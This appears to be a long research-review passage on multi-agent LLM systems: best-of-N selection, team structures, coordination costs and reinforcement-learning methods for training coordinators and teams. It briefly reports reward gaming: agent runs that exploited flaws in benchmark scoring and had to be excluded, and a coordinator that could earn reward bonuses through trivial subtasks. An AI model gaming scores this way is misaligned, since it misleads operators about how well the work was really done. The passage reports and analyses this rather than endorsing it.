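Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) did get better results from a team with a lead agent in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They used all 200 programs in ProgramBench, the program-copying benchmark that Anthropic also used. The lead could launch up to five workers, each of which saw only its own part of the job. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the lead waited for its workers to finish, averaged over three runs. The reward, from 0 to 1, comes from hidden tests of the copy's behaviour.

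| Arrangement | Reward | Cost per program | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no extra instructions | 0.521 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| One agent, told to plan, write and verify | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, brief instructions | 0.618 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Team, workers only help to plan | 0.634 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
| Team, workers help at every stage | 0.631 | $2.29 | 9.5 |

The teams scored higher than the lone agent but generally cost three to seven times as much. The cheapest improvement was better instructions, which raised the lone agent's score by 5.6 points for 14 cents. Among the teams, using workers only to explore the original program and report back worked as well as using them throughout and cost half as much. Most teams also took longer than the lone agent, whereas Anthropic's teams of three were faster. Anthropic measured the time a team took to reach a given score, while Samway and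 colleagues measured the time until it stopped working.

The study has no best-of-N comparison, but its published figures are enough to estimate one. Two runs of the better-instructed lone agent differed by an average of 0.066 per program. The better of two results is half their difference above their average, so keeping the better result for each program would give 0.610 for $0.76. If the scores on each program roughly follow a bell curve, the best of three would get about 0.627 for $1.14, close to the planning team's result at nearly the same price. The best of six would get 0.651 for $2.28, which beats the team that used workers at every stage. Keeping the better result from two planning teams would do better still, at about 0.667 for $2.24. These estimates assume that the operator can always recognise the best result. They fit Wang and colleagues' argument well, since a team and several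 lone attempts score about the same at around a dollar, while two small teams score higher than either at around two dollars.

The findings on managers also conflict less than they seem to. Samway and colleagues compared a managed team with a single agent, while Wang and colleagues compared theirs with the best of ten. A managed team can beat a single agent and still lose to the best of ten.

The studies' findings conflict on two other points. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy programs, while Wang and colleagues found them where lone agents rarely succeeded. Run length may explain this, since a lone coding agent that stops after two and a half minutes has probably missed some easy points. The studies also differ on communication. Letting coding agents message each other made no difference to Sol teams and lowered the scores of teams of Luna, the cheapest model in the family,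 by as much as 7.1 points. In the forum, a post could contain a scored solution to the whole task, which any reader could use at once. The coding workers had separate pieces, and their reports reached the lead even without messages between workers.

Both studies found limits to team size. When Sol led a team of Luna workers, using more than four workers to write or check code brought no further gain. Adding planners continued to help, and a team with sixteen planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Both studies also found that the benefit depends on the model. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash used many workers but gained nothing from them.

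### When there is no reliable verifier

An operator who can't tell good results from bad and chooses at random gets μ on average, regardless of the number of attempts. With an imperfect verifier, the gain over μ shrinks to ρ × σ × a(N), where ρ is the correlation between the verifier's scores and true quality (assuming both follow bell curves). With a ρ of 0.5 on Graph Node Classification, the best of 100 agents falls from 81.7 to 66.9 and the best of ten teams from 92.1 to 85.5. This calculation overstates the teams' advantage, because their members saw reliable scores while they worked, and the team's mean would also fall without those scores.

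*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, September 2026), from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, offers some evidence of this. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with clear levels, a team of five agents solved as many games as 33 agents working alone, although all the team's successes came from four of the 25 games. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback may not reliably rank unfinished solutions, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

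A language model can replace a coded verifier, with some loss of accuracy. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded verifier agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge agreed with them on 95. A small model trained to find agents' mistakes did better in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). It reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by choosing among several attempts, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also concludes that the remaining room for improvement is in choosing between attempts rather than producing more of them. Even a good verifier needs monitoring, because keeping the highest-scoring of 100 attempts also favours any that found a way to cheat. Wang and colleagues had to exclude runs that exploited known flaws in the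 scoring of two tasks.

Best-of-N is also unsuitable when attempts have lasting effects. An operator can't send a customer 100 different emails and keep the best one. Teams need time before the benefits of working together outweigh the effort of coordinating. In Park and colleagues' tests, lone agents outperformed teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

### Choosing a team size from a pilot run

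An operator with a budget of about 100 agents could proceed as follows.

1. Score a few solutions of known quality to check that the verifier ranks them correctly.
2. Run 20 lone agents and five teams of five. These 45 runs aren't wasted, because the best result so far stays in the running.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation for each arrangement, and its cost in whatever the operator pays for, whether tokens or machine time.
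4. Work out μ + σ × a(N) for the rest of the budget. Suppose lone agents average 40 with a deviation of 10, teams average 50 with a deviation of 8, and 50 agents remain. The best of 50 lone agents should score 62.5 and the best of ten teams 62.3, so a ten-point higher average isn't enough to justify teams.
5. If many scores sit at zero or at a maximum, don't use the formula. Average the best score over all possible subsets of the pilot runs instead. For four runs that score 40, 50, 60 and 80, the six possible pairs give an expected best-of-two of 68.3.
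6. Ignore small differences. Five teams with a deviation of 8 leave their mean uncertain by about 3.6 points. If the result is close, use lone agents, which are simpler to run. If the teams are clearly ahead, try teams of ten in the next batch, and go back to five if the predicted best score falls.

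## Choosing roles and channels of communication

An operator who has chosen to use ten agents still has to decide who assigns the work and whose results each agent can read. The table compares five structures by their links, meaning pairs of agents that can contact each other directly. More links let a discovery spread faster, but every agent has to read the messages it receives, which fill context it could have used for the task.

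| Structure | What an agent can see | Links, 10 agents | Links, 100 agents | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Its own work | 0 | 0 | Duplicated work, uncorrected mistakes |
| Flat team | Everyone's messages | 45 | 4,950 | Too much to read; nobody takes the hard parts |
| One coordinator | Workers see their own assignments; the coordinator sees every report | 9 | 99 | Everyone waits for the coordinator |
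| Tree of planners and workers | The levels directly above and below | 9 | 99 | Details get lost between levels |
| Mixture | As with a coordinator, plus some teammates | 9, plus direct links | 99, plus direct links | Conflicting instructions |

A flat team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. A message board reduces how many messages agents write, but not how many they read. If 100 agents each post one note and read all the others, they write 100 notes and make 9,900 reads. Splitting the agents into ten separate teams of ten reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 450.

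Using a coordinator requires far fewer links than connecting every agent to every other, but all the messages go into the coordinator's context. If 99 workers each send a 2,000-token report, the coordinator has to read 198,000 tokens before it can assign the next round. That is close to the length beyond which many models perform worse. The workers also can't easily catch the coordinator's mistakes, because none of them sees the whole job.

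Arranging agents in a tree divides the reading among them. One planner with ten sub-planners, each with ten workers, makes 111 agents and 110 links, and no agent has more than 11 links. But a worker's finding has to pass through four links to reach a worker in another branch. If an important detail had a 95% chance of surviving each link, it would arrive 81% of the time. *What is Project Sid?*, an account of early experiments with agents in Minecraft, gives an example in which a queen asks managers to have workers make an iron pickaxe. When one agent in the chain communicated badly, the others drifted further and further from the original goal.

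### Cursor's browser

Cursor tried two of these structures on large programming projects, and Lin explains why it abandoned the flat one. At first, every agent had the same rank. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from taking the same task, the engineers added a lock, which is meant to let only one agent change the file at a time. Some agents held the lock too long, never released it, crashed while holding it or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three.

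A little waiting is enough to cause such a collapse. Suppose a task takes ten minutes and an agent holds the lock for four of them. One agent can finish six tasks an hour. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the group can finish at most 15 an hour, the output of two and a half agents. The lock acts like the sequential part in Amdahl's formula.

The engineers then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, but the system rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was sturdier, but the agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

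Cursor's next version had planners, workers and a judge. The planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it without consulting other workers and added its changes to the shared code. At the end of each cycle the judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The engineers also tried an integrator, which checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but they dropped it because it delayed the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

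In January 2026 Cursor reported that its agents had written a web browser, which Willison calls FastRender. The agents ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Hundreds of worker agents added changes to the same version of the code with few conflicts. In a second project, agents replaced the framework underlying part of Cursor's own software. This took over three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

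A million lines of code shows that the agents kept working, but it is weak evidence of the browser's quality, and Lin gives no test score for it. He also reports that planners did not wake up when their tasks were finished, some agents ran far too long, and the group still needed regular fresh starts to stop it drifting.

The project also does not show that hierarchy alone made the difference. The new version gave agents fresh starts too, which Tan and colleagues found helpful even for a single agent, and Lin thinks the wording of the instructions mattered more than the harness or the model. Carlini's 16 agents wrote a C compiler without a manager, marking tasks as taken in small text files. Sixteen agents are much easier to coordinate than hundreds, but their success suggests that some of Cursor's early trouble came from its shared file rather than from giving agents equal roles.

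### A comparison of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied the structure and the model while keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The current version covers 260 configurations. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks). Most teams had three or four members. In flat teams, agents debated in rounds. In teams with a coordinator, the coordinator assigned and checked the work. Where agents had no contact, the system joined their answers without comparing them, so this arrangement is much weaker than best-of-N.

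The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two of the structures. For example, an increase of 81% on Finance Agent means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | No contact | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
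| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Flat teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus and WorkBench, with gains of 9% and 6%. Mixed structures lost the least on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified, where they did 39% and 2% worse. Averaged over all the benchmarks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

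Records of individual runs help to explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed its own agent, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through news and company filings one after the other and ran out of room to analyse them in depth. A coordinator could assign one agent to news and regulation, another to filings and a third to the effects on operations, then combine three useful reports. Kim and colleagues rated the two benchmarks almost equally complex, so complexity alone can't explain the difference. Whether one part of the job can proceed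 without the results of another matters more.

Teams also needed many more turns, a turn being one round in which a model reads its context and responds. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Agents without contact took 11.4 in total, flat teams 26.1, teams with a coordinator 27.7 and mixtures 44.3, an overhead of 515%. From these averages Kim and colleagues derived a formula for a team of n agents:

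turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula's exponent is larger than 1, so the number of turns grows faster than the team. Doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, and a team of ten agents would need 157. But the formula is based on averages over small teams and accounts only for their size, not their structure. Structure also matters, since with three agents, a flat team used more than twice as many turns as agents that had no contact with each other.

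The trials were also very short, averaging 4,800 tokens for the whole team. Over 157 turns, that would be about 30 tokens, or roughly a sentence, per turn, whereas a single agent had more than 600 per turn. In Park and colleagues' tests on other tasks, teams overtook lone agents only after each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues may therefore have measured the overhead of coordination in trials too short for its benefits to appear. Deployed teams are usually allowed far more tokens. Anthropic's 2025 research system, an early product in which a lead agent sent others to search in parallel, used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

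Kim and colleagues calculated that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents had no contact with each other, 7.8 times in flat teams, 5.1 times in hybrid teams and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the amplification figures did not help predict success once the other measurements were taken into account.

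Coordinators reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents overlooked facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, compared with 24.1% when they had no contact. Under mixed arrangements, agents misread messages, received conflicting assignments or understood the situation differently in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which structure suits a task. It chose correctly for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. It explained only about 37% of the variation in actual scores. A version that used only the underlying AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. They also suggest that extra agents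 tend to hurt when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't always hold, since flat teams gained on WorkBench, where a single agent succeeded on 62.9%.

### Newer models and checked handoffs

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *AutoSwarm*, tested the same structures on 117 PlanCraft problems with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Teams that communicated still did worse than a single agent, which solved 60.7% of the problems. Flat teams solved 39.3%, teams with a coordinator 48.7% and a mixture 52.1%. Agents that exchanged no messages solved 70.1%, the reverse of their result in the earlier study. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the arrangement also differed. These agents shared an environment, so one could presumably build on another's changes, and nothing combined their answers at the end.

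Li and colleagues' system, AutoSwarm, is a hierarchy and scored highest, at 74.4%. A supervisor gives each worker a task, a description of the expected result, and the conditions for accepting it. A reviewer then accepts the worker's result or sends it back with corrections. Tasks that depend on that result can't start until the reviewer accepts it.

Its lead over the agents without messages amounts to five problems in a single run, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues' tests that removed one part at a time are more useful. Without the review, success fell by 12.8 points to 61.5%, hardly better than a single agent. Without the descriptions and acceptance conditions, it fell to 70.1%. On PlanCraft, then, a coordinator that mainly passed messages made matters worse, while supervision that kept bad results from spreading seems to have helped.

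### When every agent has to agree

Communication matters more when the whole team must make the same choice. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested teams of 4 to 100 agents on small coordination puzzles. Each agent could message only its neighbours in a network, and the researchers varied the network's shape.

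In one puzzle, neighbouring agents had to choose different colours. Each agent needed to know only its neighbours' choices, and networks with few links still scored between 0.81 and 0.98 out of 1 with 100 agents. In another puzzle, all agents had to settle on the same value, and only fully connected teams did so consistently. With 100 agents, the fully connected team agreed after three rounds and used 2.6 million tokens. A "small-world" network, where most links are local and a few reach across the group, ran for 15 rounds and used 10.7 million tokens but failed because groups of neighbours had settled on different values and could not reconcile them.

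The structure with the most links was also the cheapest, because it finished soonest. This won't hold for every job, since the agents exchanged short messages about a simple choice, and long discussions among 100 agents would soon fill their contexts. Orogat and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they deliberately left out a shared board, which gives agents a common view without 4,950 separate conversations. If the choice is simple, such as which file format to use, the operator can write it into the instructions so that the agents don't have to discuss it.

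### What makes a role useful

Many systems create roles by telling one agent that it is an engineer and another that it is a researcher. Orogat and colleagues tested such labels on five data-analysis tasks, using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The labels made almost no difference, but detailed instructions on how an expert would proceed made a large difference. On one classification task, the instructions raised the score from about 65 to about 95 out of 100, with or without a job title. On another task, predicting the star ratings in customer reviews, the score rose from about 42 to as high as 100, which is suspiciously high for that task.

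Access to a tool that described the data helped on one task, but on others it made little difference or even did harm. A role is therefore worth having if it changes what an agent knows, what it may do or how it works. A reviewer that starts with an empty context and can reject a change differs from the agent that wrote the change, even if both run on the same model, but the title of reviewer alone may not make an agent different.

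Assigning roles also lets the operator use a different model for each. Cursor found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though the latter was trained specifically for programming. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is a reason not to save money on the workers, at least for research. On programming tasks, however, Samway and colleagues got good results from a strong lead with many cheap helpers. A strong model is less useful in a lead that only forwards reports than in a lead that writes most of the program itself.

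### Messages, boards and shared notes

A direct message suits a question that one agent can answer. The other agents do not have to read it, but they also cannot learn from the answer. The main danger is waiting for replies. If agent A waits for a reply from B while B waits for A's finished work, both stop. AutoSwarm checks for such circular waits before it lets an agent wait, and alerts a supervisor when a reply takes too long. Agents can do unrelated work while they wait.

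A message board suits findings that anyone might need. In software projects, the bug tracker can serve as one. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system in which some agents look for bugs and report them, others write fixes, and a third group reviews each fix before it enters the shared code. An agent can pick up a report without knowing who wrote it or whether that agent is still running. Before changing anything, each agent checks whether a person has switched the system off. The paper's goal is to set up such a factory from a single prompt, which it calls an untested hypothesis.

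Shared notes hold what the team currently believes, and agents edit them instead of adding messages at the end. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running public experiment whose agents have a group chat, email, shared documents and memory files. Each serves a different need. Agents read the chat to see what has just happened, and an agent that starts tomorrow can learn from a document what the team has decided.

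Notes go out of date, and an agent may trust an old one as much as a new one. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, so they could keep information only in the store or in messages. Without being told to, they cooperated and developed ways of managing the storage. A work team could put an expiry date on temporary notes such as "the test server is down", while keeping its specifications intact.

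### Coordination through traces

Ants can find a short route to food without communicating directly. An ant leaves a scent as it walks, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. Ants on the short route return sooner, so that route gains scent faster and attracts more ants. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which an agent changes the environment and the change guides the agents that come later.

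The scent also evaporates. An unused trail that loses a tenth of its strength each round falls below half strength in seven rounds, so an early mistake does not mislead the colony forever. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) reproduces this process with language models. One agent chooses between a short and a long path, almost at random at first and later based on trail strength and distance. A second agent strengthens the chosen trail, and a third weakens both trails to imitate evaporation. Weakening the trails is simple arithmetic that ordinary code could do more reliably and with less computation.

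Shared code works in much the same way for agents that write software. The next agent can see from a failing test what needs repair, and from a finished function what it can use, so no agent has to announce either. Carlini's agents managed without messages in this way, although the files they used to mark tasks as taken were closer to notes.

The SwarmWorld experiment separates this kind of coordination from conversation. Envisioning (2026), a technology glossary, attributes it to Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the researchers placed 200 identical agents on a grid of 72 by 54 squares with scattered supplies of chitin, cellulose, fungi, minerals and seaweed. Drought, pollution and storms struck regularly. Without assigned roles, the agents had to gather materials, build devices and write the programs that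 controlled them, so that the environment could withstand these shocks.

The experiment had four conditions:

- **Full culture:** agents could talk, post notes, teach, trade and edit one another's programs.
- **No communication:** messages, notes, teaching and trade were blocked, but agents could still inspect devices and copy their programs.
- **No explicit culture:** agents could not copy programs or inherit skills either. They noticed only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply.
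- **Separate worlds:** 100 agents each worked in a world of their own, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

Copying alone was enough for designs to develop. One agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Agents also drifted into different kinds of work. Some explored widely, while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them, and many changed roles as needs changed.

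For the final test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed what the agents had built to a series of disasters. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on average, about 25% more than the 0.0356 from the separate worlds. Agents in that shared world could neither talk nor copy programs, so merely living among one another's machines seems to have helped.

The measure favours a shared world, though, because it adds up the services of the whole village. An operator who wants one excellent design may do better with agents working in separate worlds, while one who needs many parts that work together has more reason to let them build in the same place. The 25% figure also doesn't measure how much talking would add, because agents did not talk in either of the conditions compared.

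### A colony that turned to procedure

The agents in the Minecraft colony that spent eleven minutes on one piece of bone meal had ample opportunity to talk. Tom's Hardware reported that researchers from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs had told the 50 agents to build a thriving civilisation. Zombies killed many of them on the first night. Although death carried little penalty in the game, the agents then abandoned many of their ambitious plans and concentrated on cautious survival and procedure. The researchers said this "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents".

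It resembles the timid behaviour of Cursor's equal-status agents. When a goal is as vague as a thriving civilisation, an agent can count appointing a fertiliser operator as progress, and no agent is responsible for checking whether the colony is better off. But the researchers report only one such game and don't compare it with a smaller colony or one with a leader. The problem also isn't inevitable. In *Project Sid* (2024), an earlier set of Minecraft simulations, agents developed specialised roles by themselves and both followed and changed collective rules.

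The same researchers' later games don't settle whether a leader would have helped. In Mindustry, a strategy game, a team of GPT agents that behaved like a hive won six of seven matches against Claude agents, which had a single leader but decided democratically. The teams used different models, so the result could be due to the teams' structure, the models' skill, or both.

### How shared messages narrow the search

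A message influences any agent that reads it because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. If the first post on a board proposes a method, the next agent is likely to discuss or improve that method, and its reply makes the method look better supported. Soon ten agents may be refining one idea that none of them has compared with an alternative. The copying in Wang and colleagues' teams had a similar effect.

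Sharing between agents can make their scores correlated, which reduces the gain from taking the best of N attempts. The best of ten independent attempts scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a correlation r, this gain is multiplied by √(1 − r), assuming that the mean and spread of single attempts stay the same. With a correlation of 0.5 the gain is 1.09, about the same as from four or five independent attempts. At 0.9 it is 0.49, less than from two. Sharing therefore improves the expected best score only if it raises the average score by more than it reduces this gain.

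There is little direct evidence that messages cause the narrowing. Kim and colleagues measured how similar the agents' outputs were, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity above 0.50 was associated with lower success, but the correlation was only −0.136, so it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Agents that never communicated scored 0.48, and those in flat teams scored 0.50. Most of the similarity therefore arose without messages, probably because the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions. Agents in teams with a coordinator were the least similar, at 0.41, presumably because the coordinator gave them different tasks.

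Agreement can also be useful. Contradictions made up 2.3% of the agents' reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed runs. Analysts who combine their work need to agree on last year's revenue, but they can hold different theories of why it fell. A sensible compromise is to share facts and failed attempts from the start and have each agent write down its own approach before reading anyone else's. Separate teams with separate boards preserve variety more reliably, because no agent has to resist a popular idea.

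### When a hierarchy helps

The results for and against hierarchy look contradictory partly because the coordinators did different jobs. In Wang and colleagues' test, a manager lowered scores on problems where every agent could attempt the whole solution and a program scored the results. No one had to assign work or pick the best result, so the manager mainly added delay. Cursor's agents needed direction from planners because a browser has thousands of parts, no single score shows which one to work on next, and agents left to themselves chose the easy ones.

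The choice should therefore depend first on how the parts of the task depend on each other. When each step needs the result of the last, as in PlanCraft, one agent is usually best, perhaps alongside separate attempts at the same task. When the parts are clear from the start and can be done in parallel, as in financial analysis, a coordinator can assign them and combine the reports. A tree is best suited to a very large project whose parts become clear only during the work, since planners can keep looking for new tasks while workers finish existing ones. If every agent can improve a complete solution that a program scores, a flat team with a board lets agents work without waiting for a manager.

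The evidence for trees is the weakest of these. It comes mostly from Cursor, which sells coding agents and did not publish a controlled comparison, while the controlled studies tested small teams on short tasks. The evidence is better for making someone responsible for checking a result before others build on it. A reviewer or an automatic test can do this in a flat team, without a manager who directs all the work.

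An operator can change the team's structure during a job. Samway and colleagues' coding teams, for example, did just as well when workers helped only with the planning. Several agents can explore a problem separately, and one can turn their reports into a plan. Workers can then carry out the plan, and they need to talk to each other only if their parts of the work connect.

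## Training models to work together

A model trained to reason alone has not practised deciding when to attend to a teammate's message. During its training, everything added to its context after the instruction was either its own writing or the result of a tool call it had made. An operator can tell such a model to cooperate, but messages about other agents' problems still arrive while it is reasoning. This helps to explain the disruption that Noam Brown described in OpenAI's earlier models, which, according to Understanding AI, seemed to prefer working alone.

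OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He credited OpenAI's success to models that had become more general and powerful, but hasn't otherwise explained it. Other developers have published more about their methods.

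Zarov and colleagues tested Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small in the Avalon-M1 harness, though neither model had been trained in it. Each did worse as a team with up to eight hires than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with average losses of 2.7 and 5.2 points respectively. Avalon-M1-Mini, which was trained in the harness from the same base model as Nemotron, gained 3.6 points on average. Some of the losses may come from unfamiliar tools rather than poor teamwork, since both untrained models also did better as single agents in a different harness.

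### The credit problem

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is called the reward. A common method has the model attempt each task several times and gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

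Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The software then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. This is crude even for one agent, because it also makes the useless steps in a successful attempt more likely. But useless steps also appear in failed attempts, so over many attempts their effects roughly cancel.

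It is much less clear what to reinforce when training a team. For example, four agents might work together to repair a program. One finds the fault, another fixes it, a third repeats work a teammate has already done, and the fourth breaks a test that the second has to fix. The team still succeeds. If the software rewards all four, it encourages the third and fourth to do the same again. If it rewards only the agent that made the final fix, it gives the others no incentive to find faults for a teammate.

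Judging each agent by the team's score also adds noise. Suppose the score is the sum of the members' contributions, which vary independently by the same amount. Eight teammates then add eight times as much variance as one, and averaging that out takes eight times as many attempts. Training copies of a single model offsets some of the extra attempts, because each attempt by a team of nine provides nine agents' worth of examples, but the developer still has to pay to run all nine.

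One traditional remedy is to estimate how the team would have done without a particular agent. When agents work for hours, rerunning the job once per member would take a lot of computation. Zarov and colleagues cite recent methods that estimate individual contributions, but also earlier video game research in which agents trained on the team's reward alone did just as well. DeepSeek chose an approach between these two for V4.1 Flash, adding a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's reward.

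### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, avoided the problem by training only one of the agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a coordinator that creates sub-agents, gives each a subtask and collects the results. The sub-agents run on saved versions of the model that stay fixed while the coordinator learns. The training software treats their answers as outside text, like search results. The engineers began with small sub-agents to save computing power and switched to larger ones later.

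The coordinator's reward has three parts:

reward = a × r_parallel + b × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final answer. The first, r_parallel, rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents. Without it, training can end in "serial collapse", where the coordinator does everything itself, because a coordinator that hasn't yet learnt to delegate may well score higher alone. But r_parallel also encourages the coordinator to create useless sub-agents, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. A coordinator could still earn both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks. The engineers reduced the weights a and b to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the quality of the answer counted.

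They also limited the coordinator's time instead of its total work. They measured time in critical steps, adding up over the stages of a job:

critical steps = Σ (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start five sub-agents, which need 8, 9, 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to combine their answers. The job takes 71 steps in total but only 32 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 15 steps would cut the critical steps to 17, but adding another short subtask would not reduce them. The training tasks, such as searches across many sources, were too large for one agent to finish within its limits. None included an instruction to use sub-agents, but the coordinator used more of them as training went on.

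On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the team reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. According to Kimi, the product's website, this speed-up is measured in critical steps and leads to a similar saving in clock time.

Final scores rose too, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp. Much of the BrowseComp gain comes from clean contexts. A single agent that could discard its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9%, which accounts for 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The remaining 3.5 points may come from better coordination or from more tokens, since the comparison didn't control for token count.

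Keeping the sub-agents fixed makes training more stable but limits what a team can learn. The coordinator can learn to ask for clearer reports, but the sub-agents can't learn to write them or to help one another.

### One reward for everyone, and a deadline

Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in the team and made no attempt to divide the credit. The chief executive and its specialists are all copies of one model with 120 billion parameters. The reward for attempt i is the sum of everything its members earned:

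R_i = Σ_k Σ_t r_{i,k,t}

Here k runs over the agents, t runs over the tokens in each agent's record, and r is the reward the task gave at that point. The software compares 16 attempts at each task and assigns the same advantage to every token written by any member of a team. It therefore reinforces a specialist that spent an hour on useless work in a successful team as much as the one that solved the problem. A message counts only as its sender's writing, so the software never trains an agent on text that a teammate wrote.

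The researchers used large batches to average out the noise, starting with 200 groups of attempts per update and growing to as many as 900. They say it isn't clear that the method alone would work for teams of hundreds.

A shared reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent can earn the same amount by working longer. The researchers therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline and counted only the reward the team had earned by then. Suppose a task gives one point for each test that a program passes. One agent gets ten tests an hour to pass, while a team spends half an hour planning and then gets 30 an hour to pass. After half an hour the single agent leads by five points to zero, but after two hours the team leads by 45 to 20. The researchers started with a deadline of two hours and raised it to just over five, which gave teams more time to make up for a slow start. The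 method suits tasks that reward partial progress. If a proof earns nothing until it is complete, a short deadline may leave every attempt with zero reward and the model with nothing to learn from.

The researchers also penalised a team in proportion to the number of permitted hires it didn't make. Like Moonshot's reward for using sub-agents, this kept the model practising teamwork while it was still bad at it. Because of the penalty, the number of hires is poor evidence that the model found them useful.

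### What training added to the extra tokens

Averaged over 16 benchmarks and all team sizes, including single agents, scores rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during reinforcement learning. Much of this improvement could be general skill at the tasks. To find out what teamwork adds, Zarov and colleagues compared several ways of running the trained model. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight hires. In another, eight agents worked separately and a copy of the model chose one of their answers.

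| Benchmark (scores in %) | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the largest team | Eight separate attempts | Team, up to 2 hires | Team, up to 4 hires | Team, up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Proof Bench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
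| BrowseComp-Internal (web search) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
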